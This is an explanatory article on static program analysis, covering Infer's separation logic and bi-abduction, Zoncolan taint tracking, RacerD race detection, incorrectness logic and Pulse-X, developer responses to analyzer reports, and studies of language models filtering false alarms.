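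Chou and colleagues argue that soundness is often a distraction, and this bug supports their case. Comparing an address with 0 is legal in C, so a program could contain the bug even if it were proven free of run-time errors. They point out that an analyzer can be sound only about fairly weak properties, while users want programs that work.

They also argue from diminishing returns. Suppose a program has 100 memory errors and 100 locking errors. Two quick checkers that each find 70 percent of one kind leave 60 errors, but a perfect checker for memory errors leaves all 100 locking errors. If perfecting one checker takes as much effort as writing the other, the effort is better spent on the second checker. They think it rarely makes sense to make software far more reliable in one respect than in the others.

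Defenders of sound tools reply that this calculation weights all bugs equally and includes only those a tool finds. Airliner makers need to know whether any errors of a given kind remain, and they can't learn that from a long list of fixed bugs. Even a weak property can matter a great deal, as it did for Ariane 5.

Chou and colleagues propose comparing sound and unsound tools by the number of bugs they find. This would favor unsound tools, because a sound analyzer is most valuable for proving operations safe, which adds nothing to the count. The argument from diminishing returns is also weaker when there are attackers, since they may need only one of the remaining errors. Someone published the first attack on the X Window hole five hours after the hole became public.

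There is no sound equivalent of Coverity for arbitrary code. Few companies could pay for the kind of specialized work that went into Astrée, or rewrite their software to fit such a tool. Linux uses both sound and unsound analysis. The eBPF verifier checks small programs that may come from attackers, while developers use bug-finders such as Smatch on the kernel's own code, which exceeds 30 million lines.

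## How Facebook Infer checks each code change with procedure summaries

Infer is a static analyzer that Facebook, now Meta, runs on each code change while other programmers review it. Most Coverity customers ran Coverity overnight, but Infer's developers wanted it to comment on a change within about ten minutes. Facebook's mobile apps and C++ servers contain tens of millions of lines of code, and programmers change them thousands of times a day, so Infer cannot reanalyze all of the code for each change.

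Infer analyzes each procedure on its own and stores a procedure summary, a short statement of what the procedure needs and does. When Infer analyzes the procedure's callers, it uses the summary in place of the procedure's code. An analysis that builds its result for a whole program from results for the parts is called compositional. *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, 2015) describes a nightly run over the code of Facebook's mobile apps that could take more than four hours and produced a database of summaries. When a programmer submitted a change, Infer re-analyzed only the functions the change modified and the functions that depended on them.

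### One bug in three procedures

Engineers at Facebook give an example from the Android app of the search engine DuckDuckGo. In simplified form, the code was:

```java
Feed findFeed(String id) {
    Row row = database.lookup(id);
    if (row == null) return null;
    return new Feed(row);
}

void showFeed(Feed feed) {
    open(feed.getUrl());
}

void selectFeed(String id) {
    showFeed(findFeed(id));
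}
```

The summary of `findFeed` records that it requires a valid database and returns either null or a valid feed. The summary of `showFeed` records that it requires a non-null feed. When Infer analyzes `selectFeed`, it considers both possible results of `findFeed`. It reports an error because `findFeed` can return null, which `showFeed` doesn't allow. Infer finds this error from the summaries, without reanalyzing either procedure. A DuckDuckGo developer fixed the original bug.

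Without summaries, an analyzer checking `selectFeed` would have to guess whether each call can return null. If it assumed that every call may return null, it would raise many false alarms, and if it assumed that no call does, it would miss this bug. When the Facebook engineers examined recent Infer reports that programmers had fixed, they found that most of the null-pointer errors in Java involved more than one procedure, as this one does.

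Summaries also avoid repeated work. Astrée analyzes a procedure separately at every call, which is more precise but can take much longer. In a chain of ten procedures where each calls the next one twice, an analyzer that follows every call analyzes the last procedure 512 times, while a compositional analyzer analyzes it once and reuses the summary.

The Facebook engineers timed Infer on OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library with over 300,000 lines of code. On one processor, Infer took five minutes to translate the code into its internal language and another 22 minutes to run the full analysis. After the engineers fixed one bug, a second run took 41 seconds, including the translation.

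### Separation logic

Infer has to summarize a procedure without information about its callers, and pointers make this difficult. Suppose a procedure runs `*x = 1`, which writes 1 to the memory cell whose address is in `x`. If `y` holds the same address, the write also changes `*y`. If an analyzer assumes that any two pointers might hold the same address, it has to discard most of the facts it has derived about memory after each write.

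Separation logic deals with the problem by describing memory in pieces that don't overlap. Its basic statement is that an address points to a value. For example, x ↦ 5 describes a piece of memory with exactly one cell, which has address x and content 5. If the content doesn't matter, we write x ↦ –. The formula emp describes an empty piece of memory.

The separating conjunction P ∗ Q means that the memory splits into two separate parts, one that fits P and another that fits Q. The formula x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 2 therefore implies that `x` and `y` are different addresses. The formula x ↦ – ∗ x ↦ – is false of every memory, because one cell can't be in both parts.

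A summary is a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. The triple means that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds afterward, provided C finishes. In separation logic, it also means that C causes no memory error along the way. For example, {x ↦ –} `*x = 1` {x ↦ 1} is a correct triple.

This triple mentions only the cell that the code touches. *Incorrectness Logic for Scalable Bug Detection*, a set of lecture slides, presents the rule that extends it to larger memories, called the frame rule. If {P} C {Q} is correct, then so is

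{P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R},

as long as C doesn't assign to any variable that R mentions. Taking R to be y ↦ 2, we get {x ↦ – ∗ y ↦ 2} `*x = 1` {x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 2}. The write can't affect the cell at `y`, because ∗ guarantees that it is a different cell. A summary can therefore be short even if the program's memory is enormous.

### Bi-abduction

At each call, Infer compares the memory it knows about with the memory that the called procedure needs. The two rarely match exactly. Some of what the procedure needs may be missing, and some of what Infer knows about may be left over. Bi-abduction is the search for both parts at once. Given A, the memory Infer knows about, and G, the memory the procedure needs, it looks for a missing assumption M and a leftover F such that

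A ∗ M ⊢ G ∗ F,

where ⊢ means that every memory that fits the left side also fits the right side.

Suppose A is x ↦ 3 ∗ z ↦ 7 and the procedure needs x ↦ – ∗ y ↦ –. The cell at `y` is missing, so M is y ↦ –. The procedure doesn't use the cell at `z`, so F is z ↦ 7. Infer keeps F unchanged across the call, as the frame rule allows, and adds M to what the caller needs. Infer thus discovers what a procedure needs by trying to prove it safe, so programmers don't have to write specifications.

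The solution must not contradict the facts Infer already has. M = false would satisfy every such query, because no memory state can match the left side, but the resulting summary would apply to no calls.

This is how the method deals with a use-after-free error, in which a program uses memory that it has already given back:

```c
void discard(int *x) {
    free(x);
}

void client(int *x) {
    discard(x);
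    *x = 42;
}
```

The summary of `discard` is {x ↦ –} `discard(x)` {emp}. It needs an allocated cell at `x` and leaves nothing. (C also allows a program to free a null pointer, which this summary leaves out.)

The analysis of `client` starts with emp. At the call to `discard`, the cell at `x` is missing, so `client` must require x ↦ –. After the call, the known memory is emp again. The next line writes to the cell at `x`, which is again missing. Adding it to what `client` requires would give x ↦ – ∗ x ↦ –, which is false because no caller can supply two separate cells with the same address. The attempt to prove `client` safe therefore fails.

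### When two pointers are equal

A summary that Infer derives for two distinct pointers doesn't cover calls where they are equal. In this function, `x` and `y` are each the address of a pointer:

```c
int n = 7;

int pick(int **x, int **y) {
    *x = &n;
    *y = NULL;
    return **x;
}
```

If `x` and `y` are different, the function stores the address of `n` in one cell and null in the other, then follows the first pointer and returns 7. If they are equal, the second line overwrites the first pointer with null, and the last line dereferences it.

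In the bi-abduction query at the second line, the known memory is x ↦ &n, and the line needs y ↦ –. One solution is that a separate cell at `y` is missing and x ↦ &n is left over. This solution gives the function the precondition x ↦ – ∗ y ↦ – and leads to a proof that the function is safe. The other solution is that `y` equals `x` and nothing is left over, which leads to the error.

Both solutions are correct, and the analyzer needs both to cover all calls. If it keeps only the first, the call `pick(&p, &p)` doesn't match the summary, because a single cell cannot satisfy x ↦ – ∗ y ↦ –. The Facebook engineers explain that an analyzer can continue analyzing a caller only if the call matches one of the needs in the summary. Without a match, it can report nothing and miss this bug, or report an error and raise false alarms on functions for which equal pointers are harmless.

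Covering every case takes rapidly more computation as the number of pointers grows. Two pointers can be equal or different, which makes two cases, but three pointers make five cases and five pointers make 52.

### A failed proof is not a proven bug

Separation logic was designed to prove programs safe, and Calcagno and colleagues state the soundness guarantee for Infer's algorithm in terms of safety. If the algorithm finds a triple for a piece of code, then in a certain mathematical model, no run that starts with the stated need met causes a null-pointer error or a memory leak. In 2015 the model left out concurrency and dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses which method to call as it runs. Android and iPhone apps use both, so Calcagno and colleagues warn that Infer may still miss bugs despite the guarantee.

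Facebook used Infer to find bugs, however, so the important cases were the failed proofs. A proof can fail because the program has a bug or because the analyzer is too limited to find a proof. Infer used rules of thumb to select which failures to report, and its developers refined these rules with feedback from programmers.

One of the failures was in OpenSSL:

```c
revtm = X509_gmtime_adj(NULL, 0);
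i = revtm->length + 1;
```

The first line calls a function that computes a time, and the second reads a field of the result. Infer reported that the result could be null, with a trace of 61 steps through eight procedures in six files. A procedure at call depth 4 returned the null when a conversion of the current time failed. The Clang Static Analyzer did not find this error because it doesn't follow calls from one file to another.

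Infer had not shown that the conversion could fail when OpenSSL runs, and the Facebook engineers still weren't sure after several hours of investigation. An OpenSSL developer added a test for null anyway, and other parts of OpenSSL already tested the result of the same conversion. The report was useful even though nobody had established whether it was a false alarm.

### Following untrusted data with Zoncolan

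Summaries can be even shorter if the property concerns only where data comes from and where it goes. Facebook built a second analyzer, Zoncolan, to find security holes in its web code. It uses taint analysis, which marks data from untrusted sources, such as web requests, and follows it to places where it could do harm.

One hole that Zoncolan prevents involves a form for adding a member to a group. In simplified form:

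```php
function member_path($id) { return "/groups/add_member/" . $id; }
function show_form($id)   { print_form(member_path($id)); }
function page()           { show_form(request_value("member_id")); }
```

The dot joins two strings, and `print_form` creates a form that submits to the given path. An attacker could set `member_id` to `../../users/delete_user/`. Each `..` goes up one level, so the path would lead to `/users/delete_user/`, and submitting the form would delete the user's account.

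| Function | What its summary records |
|---|---|
| `member_path` | `id` affects the returned string |
| `show_form` | `id` affects the path a form submits to |
| `page` | data from a web request affects the path a form submits to: report |

The summaries contain no strings or numbers and don't describe what a group is. Such an analysis can ignore nearly everything a function does, whereas Astrée had to track the values of all variables to avoid false alarms.

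Facebook's web code is more than 100 million lines of Hack, the company's own version of PHP. Zoncolan analyzes all of it in under 30 minutes on a server with 24 processor cores. It first works out which functions may call which others, then analyzes many of them in parallel. If functions call each other in a circle, it reanalyzes them until it finds no new data flows, and uses widening to guarantee that this ends. Where a call could run any of several methods, Zoncolan considers them all, because leaving one out could hide a flow.

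The team chose what to look for by reviewing serious security bugs from Facebook's past and asking how an analyzer could have caught each one. Programming frameworks already prevented most older kinds of bug. The rest mainly involved untrusted data that passed through several functions before reaching a sensitive operation.

### RacerD and data races

Facebook's analysis team had planned to launch a tool that would prove programs free of data races. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory at the same time, at least one of them writes to it, and no shared lock forces them to take turns. The result can depend on which thread goes first.

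Work on the proof tool began in early 2016. Ten months later, engineers converting part of Facebook's Android app from one thread to several asked for help. They had to make hundreds of classes thread-safe, and the proof tool was still about a year from launch. The team gave up on proving that races were absent and built a simpler bug-finder, RacerD, which could be ready sooner. *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) presents it as a compositional analysis that can quickly check changes to large codebases.

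Consider this Java class:

```java
class Account {
    private int balance;

    void deposit(int n) {
        synchronized (this) { balance = balance + n; }
    }

    int show() { return balance; }
}
```

The keyword `synchronized` makes a thread hold the object's lock while it runs the block. RacerD's summary of `deposit` records that the method reads and writes `balance` with the lock held. The summary of `show` records a read without the lock. RacerD compares the two summaries and reports a race, because one thread could read `balance` while another changes it.

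RacerD looks for pairs of steps that conflict, so it doesn't have to examine the orders in which the threads could run. Two methods with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but at most 100 pairs of steps can conflict. The summaries also contain some information about threads. If only the app's main thread called `deposit` and `show`, the two accesses could never happen at the same time, and RacerD would not report them.

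RacerD also tracks ownership to avoid false alarms about new objects. If a method creates an object and writes to it before any other thread can reach it, there is no race. Programmers fixed more than 2,500 races that RacerD reported in the year to March 2018.

### Proving that reports are real

RacerD misses some races, so it isn't sound, but its developers noticed that very few of its reports were false. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) proves that, under certain assumptions, every race the analyzer reports is real.

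RacerD's developers had first tried to make it miss fewer races. One developer added an analysis of how objects escape from the code that creates them, and Gorogiannis added an analysis of which names refer to the same memory. Both analyses caused too many false alarms to be put into production.

The true-positives theorem applies to a simplified programming language. Its programs have exactly two threads and one lock, every acquisition of the lock has a matching release, and procedures don't call themselves. The most important assumption is that any branch of an `if` may run, whatever its condition, and that a loop may stop after any number of passes.

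This last assumption adds behaviors that the real program may not have. The theorem guarantees that each reported race can happen in this expanded version of the program. The race can also happen in the real program if the program's conditions don't prevent it.

Sometimes a condition in the code does prevent a race. For example, one thread may prepare data and then set a flag, while another reads the data only after checking that the flag is set. If the program handles the flag correctly, the two threads never use the data at the same time, but an analyzer that ignores the condition can still report a race. Facebook's Litho library, which draws parts of the screen, contained such code. Android engineers told the Infer team to concentrate on ordinary locking, because the vast majority of Facebook's product code used that instead.

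Gorogiannis and colleagues proved the theorem for RacerDX, a modified version of RacerD, and not for RacerD itself. RacerDX reports a race only if the expressions involved, such as `account.balance`, are certain to refer to the same memory before and after the method runs. If the method might make `account` refer to another object, RacerDX drops the report. In tests on open-source Java projects, it produced 10 to 57 percent fewer reports than RacerD. The dropped reports may include real races as well as false alarms.

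Gorogiannis and colleagues point out that an analyzer that never reports anything would also satisfy a true-positives theorem. The theorem is therefore useful only for a tool that finds many bugs. They argue that RacerDX would have found thousands of bugs if Facebook had deployed it first, which is plausible given how many of RacerD's reports it keeps. The theorem also influenced RacerD, whose developers added a rule that if only one object can reach a piece of memory, the same holds for everything reachable through that memory. This rule can hide real races, but it also removes false alarms.

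### Incorrectness logic

Peter O'Hearn, who helped to create separation logic and worked on both Infer and RacerD, developed a general logic for proving that bugs exist. He published it in 2020 as incorrectness logic. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, a lecture course, compare it with Hoare's logic. Let post(P) be the set of states that the code C can end in if it starts in a state that fits P. Then

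- {P} C {Q} in Hoare logic means post(P) ⊆ Q, so Q covers every state the code can reach;
- [P] C [Q] in incorrectness logic means Q ⊆ post(P), so the code can reach every state in Q.

Q is an over-approximation in Hoare logic but an under-approximation in incorrectness logic, meaning that it covers only behaviors that can occur and may omit some of them.

Bruni and Gori use a one-line program that sets `y` to 42 if `x` is even. Suppose that `y` starts at 0 and `x` can be any integer. The table shows which descriptions of the result each logic accepts.

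| Description of the result | Hoare logic | Incorrectness logic |
|---|---|---|
| `y` is 42 | no | no |
| `y` is 42 and `x` is even | no | yes |
| `y` is 0 or 42 | yes | no |
| `y` is 42 and `x` is even, or `y` is 0 and `x` is odd | yes | yes |

The description "`y` is 42" is invalid in Hoare logic because `y` stays at 0 when `x` is odd. It is invalid in incorrectness logic because it includes the state where `x` is 1 and `y` is 42, which the program can't reach.

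Suppose the next line divides by `y - 42`. The description "`y` is 42 and `x` is even" proves that there is a bug, because the program can reach every state in that description and the division fails in all of them. The description "`y` is 0 or 42" covers every reachable state, but it doesn't prove that there is a bug, because 42 might be an impossible value that over-approximation added.

If a description contains only reachable states, so does any part of it. An analyzer can therefore replace "`x` is even" with "`x` is 4", or ignore a whole branch of the program, and every bug it proves is still real. Coverity's analyzer also stopped following some paths to save time. Incorrectness logic shows that dropping paths can make an analyzer miss bugs but not report false ones, provided it is exact about the paths it keeps.

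To prove safety, a sound analyzer must cover every path, though it may discard exact values. An analyzer based on incorrectness logic may instead drop paths, but it must keep enough information about each remaining path to exclude impossible states.

Loops also become simpler to analyze, because the analyzer needs no invariant and can stop after following a loop for a few passes. If a loop adds 1 to `x` on each pass and an error occurs when `x` reaches 242, an analyzer that stops after five passes misses the error. Incorrectness logic has a rule that can prove such an error without following all 242 passes, but a person or a tool has to find the pattern the rule applies to.

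An incorrectness triple doesn't identify which starting states lead to the error. In the example, the program reaches the error only if `x` is even, but the triple is valid with a starting condition that allows any `x`. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) presents a related logic that describes the starting states from which an error can occur. *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning* (Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues, 2025) extends incorrectness logic to work backward through a program. *Outcome Separation Logic* (2023) uses one logic both to prove programs correct and to prove that they have bugs.

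### Pulse

Pulse, a newer analysis within Infer, is based on a combination of incorrectness logic and separation logic. In separation logic, the memory left after `free(x)` is emp, which doesn't distinguish a cell the program has freed from one the analyzer knows nothing about. The combined logic therefore has to keep a record of the freed cell, written here as freed(x).

For the use-after-free example, the summary of `discard` becomes [x ↦ –] `discard(x)` [freed(x)]. Writing to a freed cell always causes an error, so `client` provably fails whenever `x` starts out allocated. The original theory only explained why a proof of safety fails at this point. Infer's developers had already recorded freed cells informally so that it could report such errors, but the theory didn't include freed cells.

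Le, Raad and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, tested the approach with an academic version called Pulse-X. They first had to decide which proven errors to report. Consider a function that does nothing except write through its argument:

```c
void deref(int *x) { *x = 10; }
```

`deref` fails if `x` is null, but most programmers would say that callers shouldn't pass null. Le and colleagues call this a latent error, because whether it occurs depends on the caller. An error is manifest if it can happen however the caller uses the function. Pulse-X reports a null-pointer error only if it is manifest or occurs in `main`, where the program starts. If another function always passes null to `deref`, Pulse-X uses the latent error in `deref`'s summary to find a manifest one in that function.

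A slightly looser rule also allows an error that requires certain memory to be allocated at the start, as in `client`. Pulse-X reports both latent and manifest memory leaks, because the caller rarely causes a leak.

Le and colleagues proved that if a procedure in a complete program has a manifest error, either the program never calls the procedure or some run of the program fails. Pulse-X can therefore report the error without tracing it back to the start of the program.

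One manifest error was in an OpenSSL function that called `app_malloc` to allocate memory and then wrote to that memory without checking for null. An OpenSSL maintainer replied that the report was false, because `app_malloc` stops the program when no memory is available. The trace from Pulse-X showed that OpenSSL had two procedures with that name, and the one in the trace didn't stop the program. The maintainer accepted the report and changed that procedure to stop the program too, after which Pulse-X no longer reported the error.

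Pulse-X also found a memory leak in a function of 426 lines. The function added a connection to a list and later freed everything on the list. If the list was null, the step that added the connection did nothing, so the program never freed the connection. The bug was nearly three years old. When a maintainer suggested a different fix, Le and colleagues ran Pulse-X on it and found that the leak was still there.

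They compared Pulse-X with Infer on an old version of OpenSSL, counting how many reports concerned code that developers had since fixed:

| Tool | Reports | Since fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse-X | 26 | 19 | 73% |
| Infer | 80 | 39 | 49% |

A larger share of Pulse-X's reports identified errors worth fixing, but Infer found about twice as many of them. The two tools had only eight of these errors in common. Pulse-X found another 280 errors that it classed as latent and didn't report. Most of these seemed harmless to Le and colleagues, although developers had fixed a few.

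Pulse-X analyzed 22,979 procedures in a newer version of OpenSSL in 16 minutes and reported 30 errors. Le and colleagues judged 15 of them real, 10 probably false and 5 uncertain. The maintainers agreed that all 15 were real and accepted fixes for them. Up to half of the reports may therefore have been false alarms, despite the theorem.

The false alarms occurred because OpenSSL calls library functions whose code Pulse-X didn't have. Pulse-X assumes that such a function may return anything and may change the memory its arguments point to, but has no other effect. The theorem doesn't cover this assumption. Dropping every report that involved unknown code would have avoided these false alarms, but it would also have lost five of the 15 real bugs.

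Pulse-X also treats integers as if they could be fractions, so it might accept a path on which `2*x == 1`, although no integer satisfies that condition. A mismatch between the mathematical model and the real program can cause Astrée to miss an error and Pulse-X to produce a false report.

Limiting the number of paths causes missed bugs, as the logic predicts. In the old version of OpenSSL, one procedure requested memory and used it without checking for null, but only if a certain counter was 0. `main` called the procedure with the counter at 0, so the error could happen. Pulse-X missed it because 20 `if` statements and two loops came before that call, and it reached its path limit first. Infer had found the same bug years earlier. *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, a keynote talk, describes runs of Pulse that kept at most 20 or 50 alternative descriptions of memory at once and followed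 each loop for five passes.

Meta adopted a slightly relaxed form of the rule about manifest errors in its own version of Pulse. Le and colleagues report that this removed enough false alarms for Meta to turn on null-pointer checks for codebases with millions of lines, and that programmers fixed over 80 percent of the resulting reports. By August 2023, Le was describing Pulse-X itself as a gatekeeper for code at Meta, in *Incorrectness Logic and Underapproximation* (2023).

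## Why programmers act on some reports and ignore others

Programmers leave many true reports from static analyzers alone. They also sometimes change code because of a report that may be false, as an OpenSSL developer did after Infer warned that a value might be null.

### The same analysis with two fix rates

When Facebook's engineers first deployed Infer, they ran it every night on all of the Android app's code. They looked through the reports and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. The programmers fixed almost none, although the engineers believed that fewer than 20 percent of the reports were false alarms. The engineers then had Infer comment on each code change during review. The fix rate, the share of reports that programmers resolve, rose to over 70 percent, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same.

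Facebook's programmers gave two explanations. A programmer who gets a report about unrelated code has to set aside the current problem and recall the other code, while the author of a change under review is already thinking about that change. A nightly list also often goes to the wrong person, since whoever caused the error may have left the company.

Chance can't explain the difference, even with so few reports. If programmers had a 70 percent chance of fixing each of 20 reports, the probability that they would fix two or fewer would be below one in ten million. But nobody assigned reports at random to the list or to code review, and several things changed at once, including the kind of bug. During review, Infer normally comments only on errors introduced by the code change under review, whereas the nightly list covered code already in the app.

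The errors left in older code may matter less, because tests and reviews have already caught many of the serious ones. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey that fits this explanation, in which Google's programmers considered 74 percent of the issues flagged by the compiler to be real problems, but only 21 percent of those found in code already checked in. The Facebook comparison therefore shows that a low false-alarm rate isn't enough to get bugs fixed, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the timing.

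Facebook's teams later stopped making claims about false-alarm rates because the code changes too fast for people to judge every report. Instead, they count the reports that lead to action and the missed bugs that are found in other ways. As of 2019, over 80 percent of the reports from Zoncolan, the security analyzer, led to action, and about 11 missed bugs had come to light. Facebook tolerates more false alarms about security because a missed security bug can do more harm, and it sends many security reports to security engineers.

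### Google's definition of a false alarm

Google had a similar experience with FindBugs, an open-source bug-finder for Java. From 2006, Google ran it every night and posted the results on a dashboard that few programmers visited. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16 percent of those reviewed. Sadowski and colleagues conclude that many of the warnings described real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

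Google's engineers then moved the warnings into code review, as Facebook did with Infer, but this attempt failed too. False alarms made programmers lose confidence in the tool. Each programmer could also filter the warnings, so colleagues reading the same change might see different ones. Google dropped the feature in 2011 when it replaced its review software.

Google now judges its analyzers by "effective false positives", which are reports that programmers see but take no positive action on.

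| | Programmer acts on the report | Programmer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The error is real | useful report | effective false positive |
| The error is not real | useful report, for example if the change makes the code clearer | effective false positive |

Under this definition, better wording can turn a false positive into a useful report. One check at Google flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. The function accepted only the placeholder `%s`, but programmers also used placeholders that work in similar functions. About once a week, someone complained that the check had miscounted, though it was right every time. The complaints stopped after its developers changed the message to state that only `%s` works.

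A check that runs in Google's compiler must produce no effective false positives, because its reports stop the programmer's work. For checks whose reports appear during code review, up to 10 percent of reports may be effective false positives. Sadowski chose that figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but it turned out to suit programmers and to match the limits at other companies.

To enforce the limit, Google gives each comment a "Please fix" button and a "Not useful" button. In early 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. If an analyzer's rate of "Not useful" clicks passes 10 percent, Google can turn it off until its developers improve it. The clicks probably understate the problem, because a comment that a programmer ignores without clicking anything is also an effective false positive under the definition, but it isn't counted.

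These standards favor simple checks. One such check catches calls like `checkNotNull("uid was null", uid)`, where the programmer has swapped the arguments. The call tests the error message, which is never null, instead of the variable. Before Google's engineers turn such a check into a compiler error, they fix every existing case in the codebase, so programmers see the error only in code they are writing. In 2018 Google did not run analyses like Infer's, which follow values across many procedures, on its whole codebase, partly because of the engineering effort and the work needed to reduce false alarms.

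### True reports that users call false

Coverity's developers set looser limits based on their experience with customers. Bessey and colleagues say that a false-alarm rate above 30 percent easily causes trouble, because people start to ignore the tool and true reports get lost among the false ones. They aim for less than 20 percent in their stable checkers, and they usually choose raising fewer false alarms over finding more bugs.

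A user's first few reports can be worse than the tool's average. Bessey and colleagues suggest that people decide a tool is no good if the first three or so reports are false. If each report independently has a 50 percent chance of being false, the first three will all be false for about one user in eight. If the chance is 20 percent, this happens to about one user in 125.

Users also reject true reports that they don't understand. Coverity flagged code like this on a machine where an integer takes up four bytes:

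```c
int a[2], b;
memset(a, 0, 12);
```

The array `a` has eight bytes, and the second line sets 12 bytes to zero. The programmer said this was intentional, because `b` comes right after `a` in memory. C doesn't guarantee that it does. Another programmer insisted that the C standard lets a program write one element past the end of an array. (The standard lets a program compute that address, but not write to it.)

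After a user has labeled one confusing report false, the next is easier to dismiss. Bessey and colleagues had hoped to eliminate false alarms through better technology, but this habit changed their minds. Users have to retrace the analyzer's reasoning by hand to accept a report, so the researchers dropped some analyses that worked but were too hard to explain. For many years they left out checkers for concurrency errors, although Coverity could find these errors without much difficulty. They could make the analysis that suppresses false alarms much more elaborate, because users never see it.

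Finding more bugs could also upset customers. Version 2.4 of Coverity found about 2,400 errors in one company's code, and the company fixed about 1,200 of them. After the company upgraded to version 3.6, the tool reported 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade had apparently undone the team's work and that the old version had missed so many errors. Some companies never upgraded, which kept their error counts falling. Coverity's developers tried to limit the change in results to 5 percent per release, which ruled out many improvements to the analysis.

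Interviews with programmers support the emphasis on explanation. Johnson, Song and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, spoke in 2013 with 16 professionals from one large company and four graduate students who had worked in industry. They counted how many of the 20 raised each kind of complaint:

| Complaint | Participants |
|---|---|
| Results are hard to understand | 19 |
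| Tools are hard to customize | 17 |
| Tools don't fit the way people work | 15 |
| Output is poor, including false alarms and long lists | 14 |
| Tools don't support teamwork | 9 |

Many of the people Johnson and colleagues interviewed wanted the tool to suggest a fix. Several thought false alarms would be less of a burden if the tools presented their results better. The researchers counted how many people mentioned each problem, not how often it made someone stop using a tool. They interviewed only people who had used such tools, so they could not learn why others never start.

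### Language models that sort alarms

At the Chinese technology company Tencent, a reviewer needs about ten minutes to check each alarm by hand, and a second reviewer checks every alarm that the first considers false. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could tell false alarms from real ones. They used 433 alarms about null pointers, array bounds and division by zero in Tencent's advertising software, of which reviewers had judged 328 false and 105 real.

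With a basic prompt, GPT-4o removed 45 percent of the false alarms but also discarded 34 percent of the real bugs. The best method, LLM4PFA, first uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold along the reported path. The model then assesses whether the program can follow that path.

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested agents, which are language models that can open files and run commands. Their largest test used the OWASP Benchmark, 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a deliberate security hole. Of the harmless programs, 98.3 percent triggered an alarm from at least one of four analyzers. They also tested the agents on samples of 50 alarms from real Java projects and 50 from real C and C++ projects.

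| Alarms | Method and model | False alarms removed | Real errors discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |
| Tencent | LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |
| OWASP Benchmark | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 22% |
| Java projects | OpenHands, GPT-5 | 93% | 67% |
| Java projects | OpenHands, DeepSeek Chat | 39% | 0% |
| C and C++ projects | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 4% |

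The share of false alarms removed is a poor measure by itself. On the Java projects, the GPT-5 agent removed nearly all the false alarms but also discarded 12 of 18 real errors. The DeepSeek agent left most of the false alarms in place but kept all 19 real errors in its runs. Overall accuracy can also mislead. An older model in the Tencent study was right 76 percent of the time by calling every alarm false.

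At Tencent, the filter with Claude Opus 4 would leave about 112 of the 433 alarms for people to read. That would cut a first round of review from about 72 hours to 19, but the filter would also discard about 13 real bugs. Du and colleagues suggest that a version using DeepSeek-R1 could replace a round of manual review without making the process less reliable. That version discards 14 percent of the real bugs, so the suggestion holds only if human reviewers miss at least as many. The study can't measure how many they miss, because their verdicts served as the correct answers.

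The errors also depend heavily on the type of bug. On the OWASP Benchmark, the agent discarded 1.1 percent of the real cases of SQL injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a database command, and 84.5 percent of the real cases of weak hashing, where a program uses an outdated function to scramble data. An agent can check for SQL injection by following the data through the code. Weak hashing depends on judgments about security, and the agent often dismissed those alarms as advice about good practice.

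The result on C and C++ is the most encouraging. Developers fixed the bugs in those projects at least ten months after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the fixes. When Xiong and Zhang stopped the agent from opening other files, its accuracy fell from 96 to 44 percent. But the sample contained only 28 real errors. The agent discarded one of them, which is compatible with a true rate of discarding real errors as high as 18 percent.

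Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Benchmarks* that results also vary with the code and the rules. They labeled four sets of warnings by hand, mostly about style, such as missing comments and unexplained numbers. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of false alarms a model catches with the share of its dismissals that are right. The best models scored from 0.52 to 0.96, depending on the set. Having several agents debate each warning usually didn't help. Whether a missing comment is an error depends on a team's standards, so the researchers had to include those standards in the prompt.

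Deshapriya and colleagues also criticize earlier tests of such filters. In one test, a filter removed 37 of 43 confirmed false alarms from real projects, but the sample contained no confirmed bugs, so the test could not show whether the filter would discard real bugs too.

Newer models are much better than the ones in these studies, so a filter built today would probably make fewer mistakes. None of the studies measured whether programmers fixed more bugs after the filtering. Programmers might fix more, even if the filter discards some real bug reports, because people tend to ignore a list that is mostly false alarms.

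### Dismissing an alarm without a proof

When a sound analyzer reports no alarms, that normally amounts to a proof that the program has none of the errors the analyzer checks for. If a language model filters the alarms, an empty list means only that the analyzer has proved some operations safe and the model has judged the rest safe. If one of those judgments is wrong, the program can still contain such an error. A bug-finder doesn't guarantee that it finds every bug, so its users can weigh the bugs a filter discards against the time it saves.

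Astrée's alarm about the two hardware registers in Airbus's control program identified a real error, because the hardware can change a register after the program tests it. Someone reading only the code would probably, and reasonably, call the alarm false, since the program tests both registers before dividing by their sum. Airbus needs every alarm resolved, and a filter that dismissed this one would have hidden the error.

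A low error rate in the filter doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose a program has ten real errors and the filter has an independent 12 percent chance of discarding each one. The chance that it discards at least one is 72 percent. If the chance per error is only 1 percent, the chance of discarding at least one is still almost 10 percent.

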